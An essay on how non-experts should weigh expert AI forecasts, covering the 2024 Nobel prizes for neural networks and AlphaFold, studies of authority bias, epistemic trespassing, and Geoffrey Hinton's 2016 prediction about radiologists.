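*Why Should I Have Opinions About AI Timelines?* recommends a middle position it calls "mindful deferring". The author doesn't expect readers to learn machine learning from scratch and build their own model of computing power, and thinks reasoning from first principles often gives worse answers than copying an expert. But the author does think readers should learn why the experts believe what they do. After spending a long time comparing the experts' qualifications, the author came to see such comparisons as a way to feel rigorous without forming a view.

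The main benefit is that a reader who knows the reasons behind a forecast can respond to news. When METR reported in late 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up, someone who had copied the AI Futures Project's date had to wait for the project to change it. Someone who knew that the date depended on how much AI was accelerating research could see that it would probably move earlier. The post is too optimistic in suggesting that all this can't take very long to learn. A few weeks of reading may be enough to find out what Hinton and LeCun disagree about, but they still disagree after decades of thinking about it.

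Lewis discusses a more precise compromise, in which people work out for themselves which considerations matter and take the probability of each from those qualified to judge it. His example is the early debate about space travel. Astronomers could calculate the acceleration a rocket would need but had no special knowledge of whether engineers could build one that achieved it, so their doubts about space travel deserved little weight. Someone who had divided the question this way would have known to ask rocket engineers, even without being able to design a rocket.

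## What the 2024 Nobel Prizes certify, and what prizes do to readers' judgement

Even readers who try to judge arguments about AI for themselves usually know who made them. Since October 2024, journalists have often introduced Hinton as a Nobel laureate before reporting what he expects AI to do, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is now a laureate too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the physics and chemistry prizes, published long explanations of the work it was rewarding. Non-experts can read them to see what the Academy examined and whether that work has much to do with forecasting.

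### A network that remembers and a machine that learns

Hopfield and Hinton won the physics prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024).

In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, described a network that can store patterns, such as small black and white pictures, and recover one of them from a damaged copy. Each node represents a pixel and connects to every other node. Hopfield gave each possible picture an "energy", using a formula from the physics of magnetic materials, in which every atom is a tiny magnet that affects its neighbours. Storing a picture means adjusting the connections until that picture has low energy.

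Suppose the picture has only three pixels, which are black, black and white. We write +1 for black and −1 for white. The connection between the first two pixels gets a strength of +1 because they match, and the other two connections get −1 because they join pixels that differ. The energy of any three-pixel picture is then

E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₂₃s₂s₃)

where each s is the value of a pixel and each w is the strength of a connection. The stored picture has an energy of −3. If someone damages it by turning the second pixel white, the energy rises to +1. The network then tries changing one pixel at a time and keeps any change that lowers the energy. Changing the first or third pixel leaves the energy at +1, but turning the second one black again brings it back to −3, so the network recovers the original picture.

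Hopfield compared this search to a ball rolling through a hilly landscape until it stops in the nearest valley. A network with more nodes can store several pictures, each in its own valley. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) notes that his network had only 30 nodes and 435 connections. He also tried 100 nodes, but that was too many for his computer. Some of today's language models have more than a trillion adjustable values.

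A Hopfield network can only recall patterns that someone has stored in it. Hinton, who had studied experimental psychology as well as AI, wanted a machine that could find its own categories, as a child learns to recognise cats after seeing a few. He and Terrence Sejnowski extended Hopfield's network and published the result in 1985. They called it the Boltzmann machine, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose equation relates the energy of a state to its probability:

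probability of a pattern ∝ e^(−E/T)

The temperature T controls how much more likely low-energy patterns are than high-energy ones. If T is 1, a pattern with an energy of −3 is about 55 times as likely as one with an energy of +1. A Boltzmann machine therefore keeps moving between patterns and spends most of its time in those with low energy, rather than always stopping in the nearest valley.

To train the machine, researchers feed examples to its "visible" nodes and adjust the connections to make the machine as likely as possible to produce those examples itself. Its "hidden" nodes receive no data directly but help it capture what the examples have in common. After training, it can recognise or create new examples of the same kind, which is why the Academy calls it an early generative model. The original version was very slow. In 2006 Hinton and three colleagues used a stack of simplified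 Boltzmann machines to give a many-layered network a better starting point for training, which helped revive interest in such networks.

Today's language models are not Boltzmann machines, but press coverage could give readers a different impression. CBS News reported that Hinton won the prize for work on neural networks that included a 1986 method for predicting the next word in a sequence, which makes the prize sound like a credential in chatbots. Neither the Academy's press release nor its account for the general public mentions that method. The citation is broad enough to cover most of Hinton's work in the 1980s, so CBS News was not far wrong about his career, but the work the Academy described to the public was on recognising patterns.

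### Protein shapes and a contest with hidden answers

The chemistry prize was for work on proteins, which are long chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. A protein's shape determines what it does. David Baker received half of the prize "for computational protein design", and Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*, 2024).

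Baker began with a shape and looked for a chain of amino acids that would fold into it. He and his colleagues wrote a program called Rosetta, which assembles short pieces of known proteins and searches for the sequence that best fits the target. In 2003 they used Rosetta to design Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a folding pattern that nobody had found in nature. They then made the protein, and X-ray measurements showed that it had the planned shape. Baker's group has since designed proteins that can serve as drugs, vaccines and tiny sensors.

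Hassabis and Jumper worked in the opposite direction, from the sequence to the shape. A program can't try every possibility, because a chain of 100 amino acids could in theory take about 10⁴⁷ shapes. But comparing the same protein in different species helps, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. AlphaFold2, the program that Jumper and Hassabis's team at DeepMind presented in 2020, compares related sequences from many species while estimating the distances between pairs of amino acids. It uses each set of results to improve the other, and then calculates where the atoms should be.

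The evidence that it works comes from a contest called CASP, which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994. Every two years, laboratories that have just measured the shapes of some proteins keep the results secret until entrants have submitted their predictions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024) explains the scoring. The judges lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of certain carbon atoms that fall within a set distance of their true positions. They repeat this for several distances, typically between 1 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and average the percentages. For example, if the percentages at four distances were 70%, 90%, 98% and 100%, the score would be 89.5%.

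| Contest | Best score on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| Up to 2016 | below 40% |
| 2018, first version of AlphaFold | about 60% |
| 2020, AlphaFold2 | about 90% |

Scientists generally consider 90% as good as a laboratory measurement, since laboratories make small errors too. The contest gave all entrants the same questions and counted their failures, as a forecasting tournament does.

But the word "prediction" in the citation could mislead readers of Hassabis's opinions about AGI. AlphaFold2 predicted shapes that the proteins in the contest already had, and it had learnt from a large database of earlier measurements. No such database exists for societies that have built AGI. The success does suggest that Hassabis judged well which scientific problem AI could soon solve, which is closer to forecasting than anything the Academy described in Hinton's work. It is still only one success,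 and the Academy rewarded him for solving the problem rather than for forecasting when it would be solved.

*Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (Physics Today, 2024) described the AI that Hassabis and Jumper used as "the method that earned its developers this year's Nobel Prize in Physics". This is true only in the broad sense that AlphaFold2 is a neural network. Its design comes from the transformer, not from Hopfield's network or the Boltzmann machine. The same Academy awarded both prizes and announced them on consecutive days. Both were for useful inventions, so neither is a judgement on whether AI is dangerous. But a reader could easily mistake them for two independent judgements on AI, or count AlphaFold2's success in Hinton's favour.

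### Whether the physics prize was for physics

Some physicists complained in 2024 that neural networks belonged to computer science, and the physics prize surprised Hinton too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that when the committee called, Hinton put the odds of "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" winning it at perhaps one in two million. He told CBS News that he had dreamt of winning a Nobel for working out how the brain works, and added, "I didn't figure out how the brain works, but I won one anyway".

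The American Institute of Physics (2024) defended the award on the day of the announcement. Its chief executive, Michael Moloney, said that the laureates had drawn on condensed-matter physics and statistical mechanics, and that the prize also celebrated work across disciplines. The Academy made a similar argument and added that physicists now depend on neural networks. Physicists have used these networks to search for the Higgs particle, remove noise from gravitational-wave measurements and look for planets around other stars.

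The laureates' use of physics is a better defence of the 2024 physics prize than the usefulness of neural networks to physicists, who also depend on computers and statistics. Hopfield's claim to the prize is strong, since he was a physicist who took his energy formula from magnetism. Hinton's is weaker, because he borrowed a nineteenth-century equation to solve a problem about learning. Neither man discovered a new law of nature, but the physics prize has gone to practical inventions before, including the integrated circuit in 2000. The award seems reasonable to anyone who accepts those earlier prizes.

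The dispute matters to someone deciding whether to believe Hinton about AI mainly because of who judged his work. Computer scientists had already given him the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and six years later a physics committee honoured him for related work, most of it decades old. People who knew about the Turing Award therefore learned very little from the Nobel about his ability, and nothing about whether his warnings were right.

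### What laureates and their audiences do with the prize

Hinton's public profile changed much more than the evidence did. Two months after the announcement, strangers were regularly asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence over a plane's intercom, according to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows*. He was also receiving a great many interview requests. His main warning had not changed since May 2023.

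News articles now mention Hinton's Nobel Prize when reporting his views on many subjects. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, calls him a "computer scientist and Nobel laureate" before reporting his views on the labour market. Ma (2026) mentions the prize in the same sentence as his forecast that AI will cause a surge in unemployment and profits. Neither Hopfield's energy formula nor the Boltzmann machine helps predict how employers will respond to a new technology, and an economist without a Nobel Prize would probably know more about that.

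Some introductions also make his forecasts sound firmer than they are. GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton* mentions the prize, then describes him as warning that AI will "eventually destroy humanity itself". Hinton usually says that this might happen, and he puts the chance at 10% to 20%. A listener who trusts the introduction would think a Nobel laureate is certain that AI will destroy humanity.

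When Hinton forecast an AI "Chernobyl" in November 2026, news organisations in several countries repeated it from the Guardian. The Hungarian site 444 called him "Nobel Prize-winning" and said the British press likes to call him the godfather of AI. The Greek journalist Αρσενίου (2026), in *Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, called him one of the so-called godfathers. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* used the nickname and mentioned the prize. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV credited him with formulating the concept of neural networks in the 1970s, but the Academy's account traces the idea to the 1940s. Errors like this fit the pattern of cumulative advantage.

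In the same interview, Hinton gave opinions that have even less to do with his research. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks of AI but would rather have the money. He made clear that this was an opinion by adding "That's my belief", and he may have heard things at Google that support it. But anyone who repeats the claim as a Nobel laureate's finding treats the prize as evidence of three businessmen's private motives.

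He also wants an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Companies would have to show the regulator that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, to argue that suing companies after the damage is not enough.

A non-expert can judge this argument without knowing who made it. Thalidomide is a good example, because lawsuits could not undo the harm. But the comparison with drugs is weaker in another way, because a drug company tests a product on patients with a particular disease, while one AI model may have thousands of uses, and nobody knows how to add up their benefits and harms in a single trial. A minister may agree to a meeting because Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and that seems harmless if the minister then asks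 about such problems.

Campaigners also use prizes. In 2025 laureates signed an international call for red lines on AI and another to halt the development of superintelligence. Hinton also signed the October 2026 letter on containing AI models that can hack. It helps readers of such letters to check which prizes the laureates won, because a count of laureates can include a physicist, an economist and a peace prize winner, whose knowledge differs and in some cases doesn't cover AI. The other laureates may also be relying on Hinton's judgement, in which case their signatures add little to his.

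### "The ultimate appeal-to-authority"

People who worry about AI have openly discussed whether they should use the prize in this way. When the Academy announced it, someone asked in an online forum post titled *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* whether Hinton's concern was strong evidence of an existential risk ("x-risk") or just useful for persuading the public. Neither Hinton nor LeCun had changed the writer's own mind much.

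Most people who answered thought the main value was in persuasion. One said Hinton had "gained maximum reputation" by winning both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize, and called him "the ultimate appeal-to-authority". They admitted that citing him was not a very rational argument, but said that dismissing an idea because of its low status was even less rational.

Another answer, more usefully, treated Hinton's concern as evidence that worrying about AI wasn't silly, which is different from evidence that the worry was correct. Hinton's fear refutes the claim that no serious researcher fears AI, whether or not he is good at forecasting, and the prize helps outsiders see that he is serious. But the AI Impacts surveys had already refuted that claim, so anyone who knew about them didn't need Hinton's prize to refute it.

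Hinton feels a duty to use all his reputation for this cause. If he risks losing it, his warnings are more believable, because a person who expected to be wrong would have more reason to keep quiet. But he risks little by warning about extinction. The Academy does not take back a prize when a laureate makes a bad forecast, and if AI hasn't taken over by 2040, he can still say that it was always only a possibility. He risked more with his "Chernobyl" forecast, which has a date.

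### The same paper under three names

Experimenters can test whether a famous name affects people's judgement by changing the name and nothing else. Huber and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck did this in 2022, in a study that *Pandora's Box* summarises. They emailed 3,300 researchers to ask them to review an economics paper for a journal. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, had written it with his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. Some of the emails named only Smith, some named only Inoua and some named neither.

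| Name in the invitation | Agreed to review |
|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% |
| None | 30.7% |
| Inoua | 28.5% |

Smith's name raised the share who agreed by about eight percentage points compared with no name, while Inoua's lowered it by about two. In total, 821 of the 3,300 researchers agreed, or about 25%. Every percentage in the table is higher than that, so the table's percentages probably leave out people who never replied.

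People who agreed to review the paper because they admired Smith might also have rated it generously. To avoid this problem, the experimenters took the reviewers whose invitation had named no author and randomly gave each of them the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The version with Smith's name got the highest marks. The paper was the same in all three versions, so its quality could not explain the difference.

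This result is good evidence that a famous author's name affects specialists as well as the general public. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers behaved irrationally, because a reviewer can't check everything in a paper and may reasonably expect someone with Smith's record to have made fewer hidden mistakes than a recent student. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the prize, because Smith also differed from Inoua in age, experience and citations. An economist with 54,000 citations and no Nobel Prize might have received equally high marks.

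Other studies of names in science have mixed results. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign that reviewers of abstracts favoured authors from prestigious countries and universities. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* compared how long journals took to publish papers by their top ten authors and by everyone else. The gap was wider at journals whose reviewers knew who the authors were, as expected if names influenced reviewers. But whether a paper was by a top author explained only about 4% of the variation in publication times. A Nobel Prize may influence people more than a university's name does because it is much rarer, though these studies did not test that.

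### Whether the public follows experts at all

The Innsbruck reviewers were scientists, who are used to relying on one another. Most people seem much less willing to follow experts' forecasts, at least in economics. In *I know best*, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024) asked 3,000 Americans in November 2020 to predict whether unemployment and inflation would rise or fall. A correct answer could earn $10. Participants then decided whether they would change their prediction if at least 90% of a group of economists from institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the World Bank had predicted the opposite.

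Only 24% of participants would switch on unemployment and 34% on inflation. The results were similar when the economists' majority only had to be 60%. When the majority consisted of other participants of a similar age, 14% to 16% would switch.

This is surprisingly stubborn for someone trying to earn the $10. A participant who was 70% sure that unemployment would fall should still have switched if they thought such a large majority of economists was right more than 70% of the time, and one who was only guessing should have switched if they thought the economists did any better than a coin toss. Yet participants with little confidence in their own answers were also reluctant to switch, so Agranov and colleagues conclude that most people believe economists know little that would help with these predictions.

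Willingness to follow the economists varied greatly between groups. On inflation, almost half of young, highly educated, Democratic-leaning participants would follow them, compared with 18% of older, less educated, Republican-leaning participants. On unemployment, the figures were 40% and 12%. An expert's endorsement may therefore sway people who read long interviews with Hinton but have little effect on many other voters.

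Polls can miss this because they often ask about scientists' motives rather than their ability to predict. Agranov and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Funk, in which 76% of people had relatively high confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, compared with 27% for elected officials. The figure was 90% for medical scientists and 68% for climate scientists. The experiment removed any doubt about motives, since the economists had made their predictions to earn money for themselves and participants could copy them. People may believe that a scientist means well and still doubt that the scientist can predict the future, which seems a fair attitude to Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

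Votes are an even poorer measure of whom people trust on AI. Tom's Guide suggests that most American voters share Hinton's views, citing 37 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres and one to let them expand. But people can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills without having an opinion on superintelligence.

The studies by Huber and by Agranov suggest that people may misjudge whom to defer to. A near-unanimous group of economists should usually influence readers more than a single celebrated one, but the Americans in Agranov's experiment mostly ignored the group, while the Innsbruck reviewers in Huber's study responded to the single name. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies had different participants and tasks.

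### Useful filter or misleading signal

One can defend prizes as a filter. Few people win a Nobel Prize without doing exceptional research, specialists examine that research over many years, and a prize is very hard to fake.

A reader who knows nothing else about two AI researchers has some reason to listen first to the one with a Nobel Prize. The case against prizes is that they also influence how readers judge claims far outside the work the committee examined.

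How much a prize should count depends partly on whom we compare the winner with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation between research ability and forecasting ability is 0.2. A laureate whose research ability is three standard deviations above the average for AI researchers would then be expected to be about 0.6 standard deviations above average at forecasting (0.2 × 3). On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the laureate would have about a 67% chance of being a better forecaster than someone of average research ability. But readers rarely have to choose between Hinton and an average researcher. Against a rival whose research ability is 2.5 standard deviations above average, the laureate's chance would fall to about 53%. If the correlation were zero, both chances would be 50%.

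Sejnowski is a real example of such a rival. He invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton and presumably understands it equally well. The Nobel rules allow three people to share a prize, but the Academy chose only two. It may have had good reasons, such as Hinton's later work, but none that would make Sejnowski a worse judge of what AI will do in 2035. If journalists and officials give Hinton's forecasts much more weight than Sejnowski's because of the prize, they are not basing that difference on evidence about forecasting.

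An experiment to find out whether prizes inform or mislead readers would have to measure both whether laureates forecast better than similarly cited researchers who have not won, and how far readers move towards a forecast when they learn that a laureate made it. For the first measurement, both groups would answer the same questions, which would resolve within a year or so, and the experimenters would compare their Brier scores. For the second, the experimenters could use the Innsbruck design to avoid lying to anyone. A laureate and an unknown colleague could agree on a forecast, and the experimenters could truthfully show it under either name.

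If laureates scored clearly better and readers moved only a little further towards their forecasts, the prize would be helping readers identify better forecasters. If the two groups scored almost the same, but readers moved 60% of the way towards a laureate's forecast and only 30% of the way towards the same forecast under the colleague's name, the prize would be misleading them. The experimenters could also include laureates whose prizes had nothing to do with the questions. If a prize for protein design moved readers as much as one for neural networks, readers would be responding to the word "Nobel" rather than to the work it recognised.

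AI has too few Nobel laureates for the part about accuracy. Economics would be a better place to start because it has dozens of living laureates, and governments publish inflation and unemployment figures every month. Agranov and colleagues have already designed most of the part about readers, and their design would only need one laureate in place of the majority of economists. A clear result would still not settle how much weight to give Hinton's forecasts about extinction, since nobody can score them and skill at predicting next month's inflation may not help with them.

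Hinton's own prize makes a rougher test possible. Someone could show people one of his interviews from 2023, tell half of them that he later won the Nobel Prize, and ask everyone how likely they think an AI takeover is. He gave the interview before he won, so the prize could not have improved what he said in it. Some difference between the groups might be reasonable, because people who had never heard of him would learn that he was a distinguished scientist. But people who already knew about his Turing Award should hardly change their estimates.

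## Whether skill at building AI carries over to predicting its effects

Hinton has spent decades studying what AI will be able to do, but his forecasts about jobs, medicine and human survival also depend on how hospitals, employers and governments behave, which he has not studied. One of those forecasts, about radiologists, is now old enough to provide some evidence of how much his skill with neural networks helps him predict that behavior.

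### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later the Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He then claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of an epistemic trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks competence. Ballantyne objects to the chemist's confident opinion about vitamins, not to his investigating them.

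Trespassing is harder to notice when part of the question falls within the expert's field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will replace radiologists is also a hybridized question. A computer scientist knows how well machines recognise images, a radiologist knows what the job involves, an economist can estimate how many scans people will want at a lower price, and a lawyer knows who may sign a diagnosis.

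Ballantyne considers three defences trespassers might give. The first is that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology, but people who know little about a field are badly placed to judge it worthless. The second is that their own evidence already settles the question, but then they have to explain why well-informed people still disagree about it. The third, which an AI researcher would most naturally use, is that their skills work just as well in the new field.

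Psychologists have found that skills often carry over poorly, especially between tasks that differ a lot. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired an air gun at an underwater target. Those who had first learnt how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school.

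People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number. An AI researcher who turns a trend in image recognition into a forecast of employment may be making a more sophisticated version of this mistake. Ballantyne thinks that anyone who claims that their skill carries over to a new field should show a record of good judgement there, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should play some.

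### When outsiders are right

Experts sometimes need to cross into other fields to do their own jobs. A blood specialist in charge of a patient may reasonably reject a cancer specialist's plan for a bone marrow transplant if the patient can't absorb enough food to cope with one. Both specialists share a lot of medical knowledge, and the blood specialist knows more about this patient. So when an expert leaves their field, we should also ask how much the new question has in common with the old ones, and whether people in neighbouring fields think the expert is making sense. A computer scientist who has built tools with radiologists for ten years can speak about how they read scans, though perhaps not about hospital budgets.

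In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objects more broadly that Ballantyne never explains who decides where a field's boundaries lie. Experts mostly decide who counts as an expert, so a group can occupy a subject for years without having the knowledge it claims, which Smith calls epistemic squatting. His example is a school of macroeconomists, some of them Nobel Prize winners, whose models bore little resemblance to the real economy. Other economists had refuted the models for years, but the school kept its influence until critics took their case to the public.

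Smith also thinks outsiders bring new ideas. In one study he cites, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get workers to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more original solutions for the other groups than for its own. Nate Silver moved from analysing baseball statistics to political forecasting and pushed the established forecasters to improve.

These are good reasons to let outsiders speak, but they don't help us decide which outsiders to believe before the results are in. A company can try the skaters' ideas and drop the ones that fail. Anyone could check Silver's forecasts against election results within months. Nobody can yet test an outsider's opinion about AI in 2045, so a non-expert who believes it now must rely on something other than results.

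### What Hinton said about radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists. He added that "it might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already". MRIquestions, an educational website about medical imaging, has one of the fullest versions of his remarks.

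People who repeat Hinton's 2016 prediction often overstate it. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) reports that he expected the profession to disappear within five years. His coyote comparison suggests something like that, but the five years referred to how well machines would perform. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction about machines from the advice about training. The coyote comparison implies a third claim, about employment. The three claims need different evidence, and some turned out worse than others.

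### Whether AI reads scans better

The first claim, the one closest to Hinton's own field, is partly right. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, a Spanish radiologist trained in AI says that AI reads emergency images of the chest, bones and muscles about as well as a general radiologist but worse than a specialist in those images. If AI only matches generalists on some kinds of image, it was not better than radiologists as a whole by 2021.

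Hinton gave no probability. If we take "completely obvious" to mean 95%, the five-year forecast gets a poor Brier score of about 0.90. The ten-year version is harder to score because he said only that it "might" take that long. A contributor to the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took it to mean that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, leaving aside any legal need for a doctor. AI has not met that standard, but the standard is stricter than anything Hinton said about reading images.

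Hinton reasoned that a machine would get far more experience than any doctor. This works for photographs of dogs or flowers, which exist in their millions. UBC Data Science and Health (2026) explains that developers don't have even thousands of CT scans for each of the hundreds of diseases that a radiologist learns to recognise, and that a single scan can contain hundreds of images. Most of the available programs therefore look for one problem in one type of image. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa as saying that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. So Hinton was too optimistic about both the machines and how hospitals would use them. Forecasting better required knowledge of medical data, which a computer vision researcher could easily lack.

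Radiologists would still be useful even if a program were better on average. Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, in which AI finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.5% of the nodules (5% of 10%), so together they find 99.5%. If radiologists miss every nodule that the AI misses, they add nothing. Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine that AI makes some mistakes that people would not, which suggests that the real benefit lies between these two cases. The radiologist then has the difficult job of spotting the program's rare errors among many correct answers.

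### Jobs, vacancies and pay

The claim about employment has clearly failed so far. Most of the American figures below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, and the number of training posts comes from Mousa.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | not given | up about 10% in ten years |
| Training posts offered, 2025 | 1,208 | up 4% in a year, to a record |
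| Advertised jobs, May 2026 | 7,469 | not given |
| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000 | up 9% in a year |
| Caseload, early 2025 | not given | up 25% since 2018 |

About 1,470 of the advertised jobs had been open for more than 60 days. Gans gives a lower average income, $520,000, and also dates it to 2025. His figure and the $571,000 figure probably describe consecutive years, since a 9% rise to $571,000 would have started from about $524,000.

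Some other published figures are less informative than they look. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400, a rise of 55%, but that is one famous hospital, and the national increase was about 10%. Townhall cites a projection that the profession will grow by roughly 26% over the coming decades. Assodigitale gives the period as three decades, which works out to less than 1% a year. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, mentions a shortage of about 600 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are the technologists who operate the scanners, while Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the results.

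AI may have affected radiologists' work even though demand for them is strong. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so hospitals would probably have needed more radiologists even without AI. The law also protects the job, because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Even if Hinton had been right about what AI could do, he would have needed to know about such rules to forecast employment.

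These rules also weaken a lesson that Gans draws from the case. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. If the canary dies, the air may be bad or the bird may have been ill, but if it lives, the miners can be confident that the air is safe. Since radiologists seemed unusually exposed to AI and are doing well, he thinks we should be more confident that AI won't displace other workers. But radiologists may be doing well partly because insurers insist on a licensed human. Many office workers don't have that protection, so the survival of radiologists is weaker evidence about them.

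### The advice to stop training

Advice can be bad even when the forecast behind it is reasonable, because it also depends on how much harm would follow if the forecast were wrong. American radiologists often spend five or six years in specialist training, so hospitals could not have quickly reversed a decision to stop training them. Assuming about 1,100 training posts a year, a little below the recent level, and five years of training, closing every post from 2017 would have removed five years' worth of new radiologists, or about 5,500 people, by the end of 2026. Even without that loss, employers had 7,469 jobs to fill in May. If hospitals had ignored the advice and Hinton had been right, the country would have had some expensive specialists with too little to do, which is a much smaller problem than patients waiting for a cancer diagnosis.

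Hospitals plainly ignored it, but whether it put off students is harder to establish. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing the profession might discourage medical students and make the shortage worse, but her concern isn't evidence that this has happened. A doctor writing in The New Republic was at college in 2016, heard that the job would soon be obsolete and went into it anyway, but we can't tell from one case how many others chose differently.

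The record number of training posts doesn't show whether Hinton discouraged students from applying, because hospitals decide how many posts to offer. Reincke says radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties, which makes a large and lasting effect unlikely. A better test would compare applications per post before and after 2016 with those in specialties that nobody expected AI to replace. Even then, it would be hard to separate Hinton's influence from that of others who made similar predictions. A 2016 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by the AAMC, the association of American medical schools, predicted that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists" and soon exceed human accuracy.

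An oncologist co-wrote that article, so people in medicine made the mistake too. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, and Bengio were on stage with Hinton, and Gans recalls that neither objected. Gans himself found the argument compelling at the time. He and his co-authors later examined what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overruling the machine. They did better than Hinton because they studied the job, but they also risked less because they avoided saying whether radiologists had a future.

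### How Hinton explained the mistake

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. These explanations are not very convincing. Someone talking only about image analysis has no reason to tell hospitals to stop training doctors, and the claim that he was right about the direction can't be proved wrong without a new date.

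His account in a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), is much more useful. The first of his two reasons was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read scans faster, so each scan costs less and doctors order more of them.

AI can speed up diagnosis without reducing the number of radiologists needed, if the number of scans grows enough. Gans reports that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. If AI halved the diagnosis time per scan and radiologists' other work grew in line with the number of scans, each scan would take five-sixths as much of a radiologist's time as before. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 20%. If AI did all of the diagnosis, the number of scans would have to grow by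 50% to keep everyone employed.

Hinton's second reason was that he hadn't known what radiologists do. A former student of his who had a medical degree didn't much like people and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. "He was my model for radiologists," Hinton said. Radiologists also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, likewise says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. This is a clear case of experts making judgments outside their field, and Hinton deserves credit for describing it so frankly.

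Hinton's memory of the event was less accurate. He told Big Technology that he hadn't thought of the remark as a public statement and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". But in the recording from the Toronto conference he mentions having already said it at a hospital, and he repeated it in an interview for *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017). He therefore made the forecast at least three times, and on one of those occasions he knew that radiologists had disliked it. Their dislike didn't show that the forecast was wrong, but he could have asked them what he had missed.

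He also understated the evidence in his favour when he said that regulators had approved roughly a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. Assodigitale reports that the United States had authorised 1,400 AI medical devices by early 2026, and that about three quarters of them, or more than 1,000, were for radiology, although some of these sort images or help write reports.

Hinton's predictions in the June interview are mixed evidence that he has learnt from his 2016 mistake. He distinguished between elastic and inelastic demand before predicting what would happen to other jobs, which he had not done in 2016. But he also said that demand for call centres was not so elastic and that AI would replace everyone who works in them. The interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests were letting staff spend longer on difficult ones. Hinton may still be right, but he was again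 judging an occupation from one part of its work.

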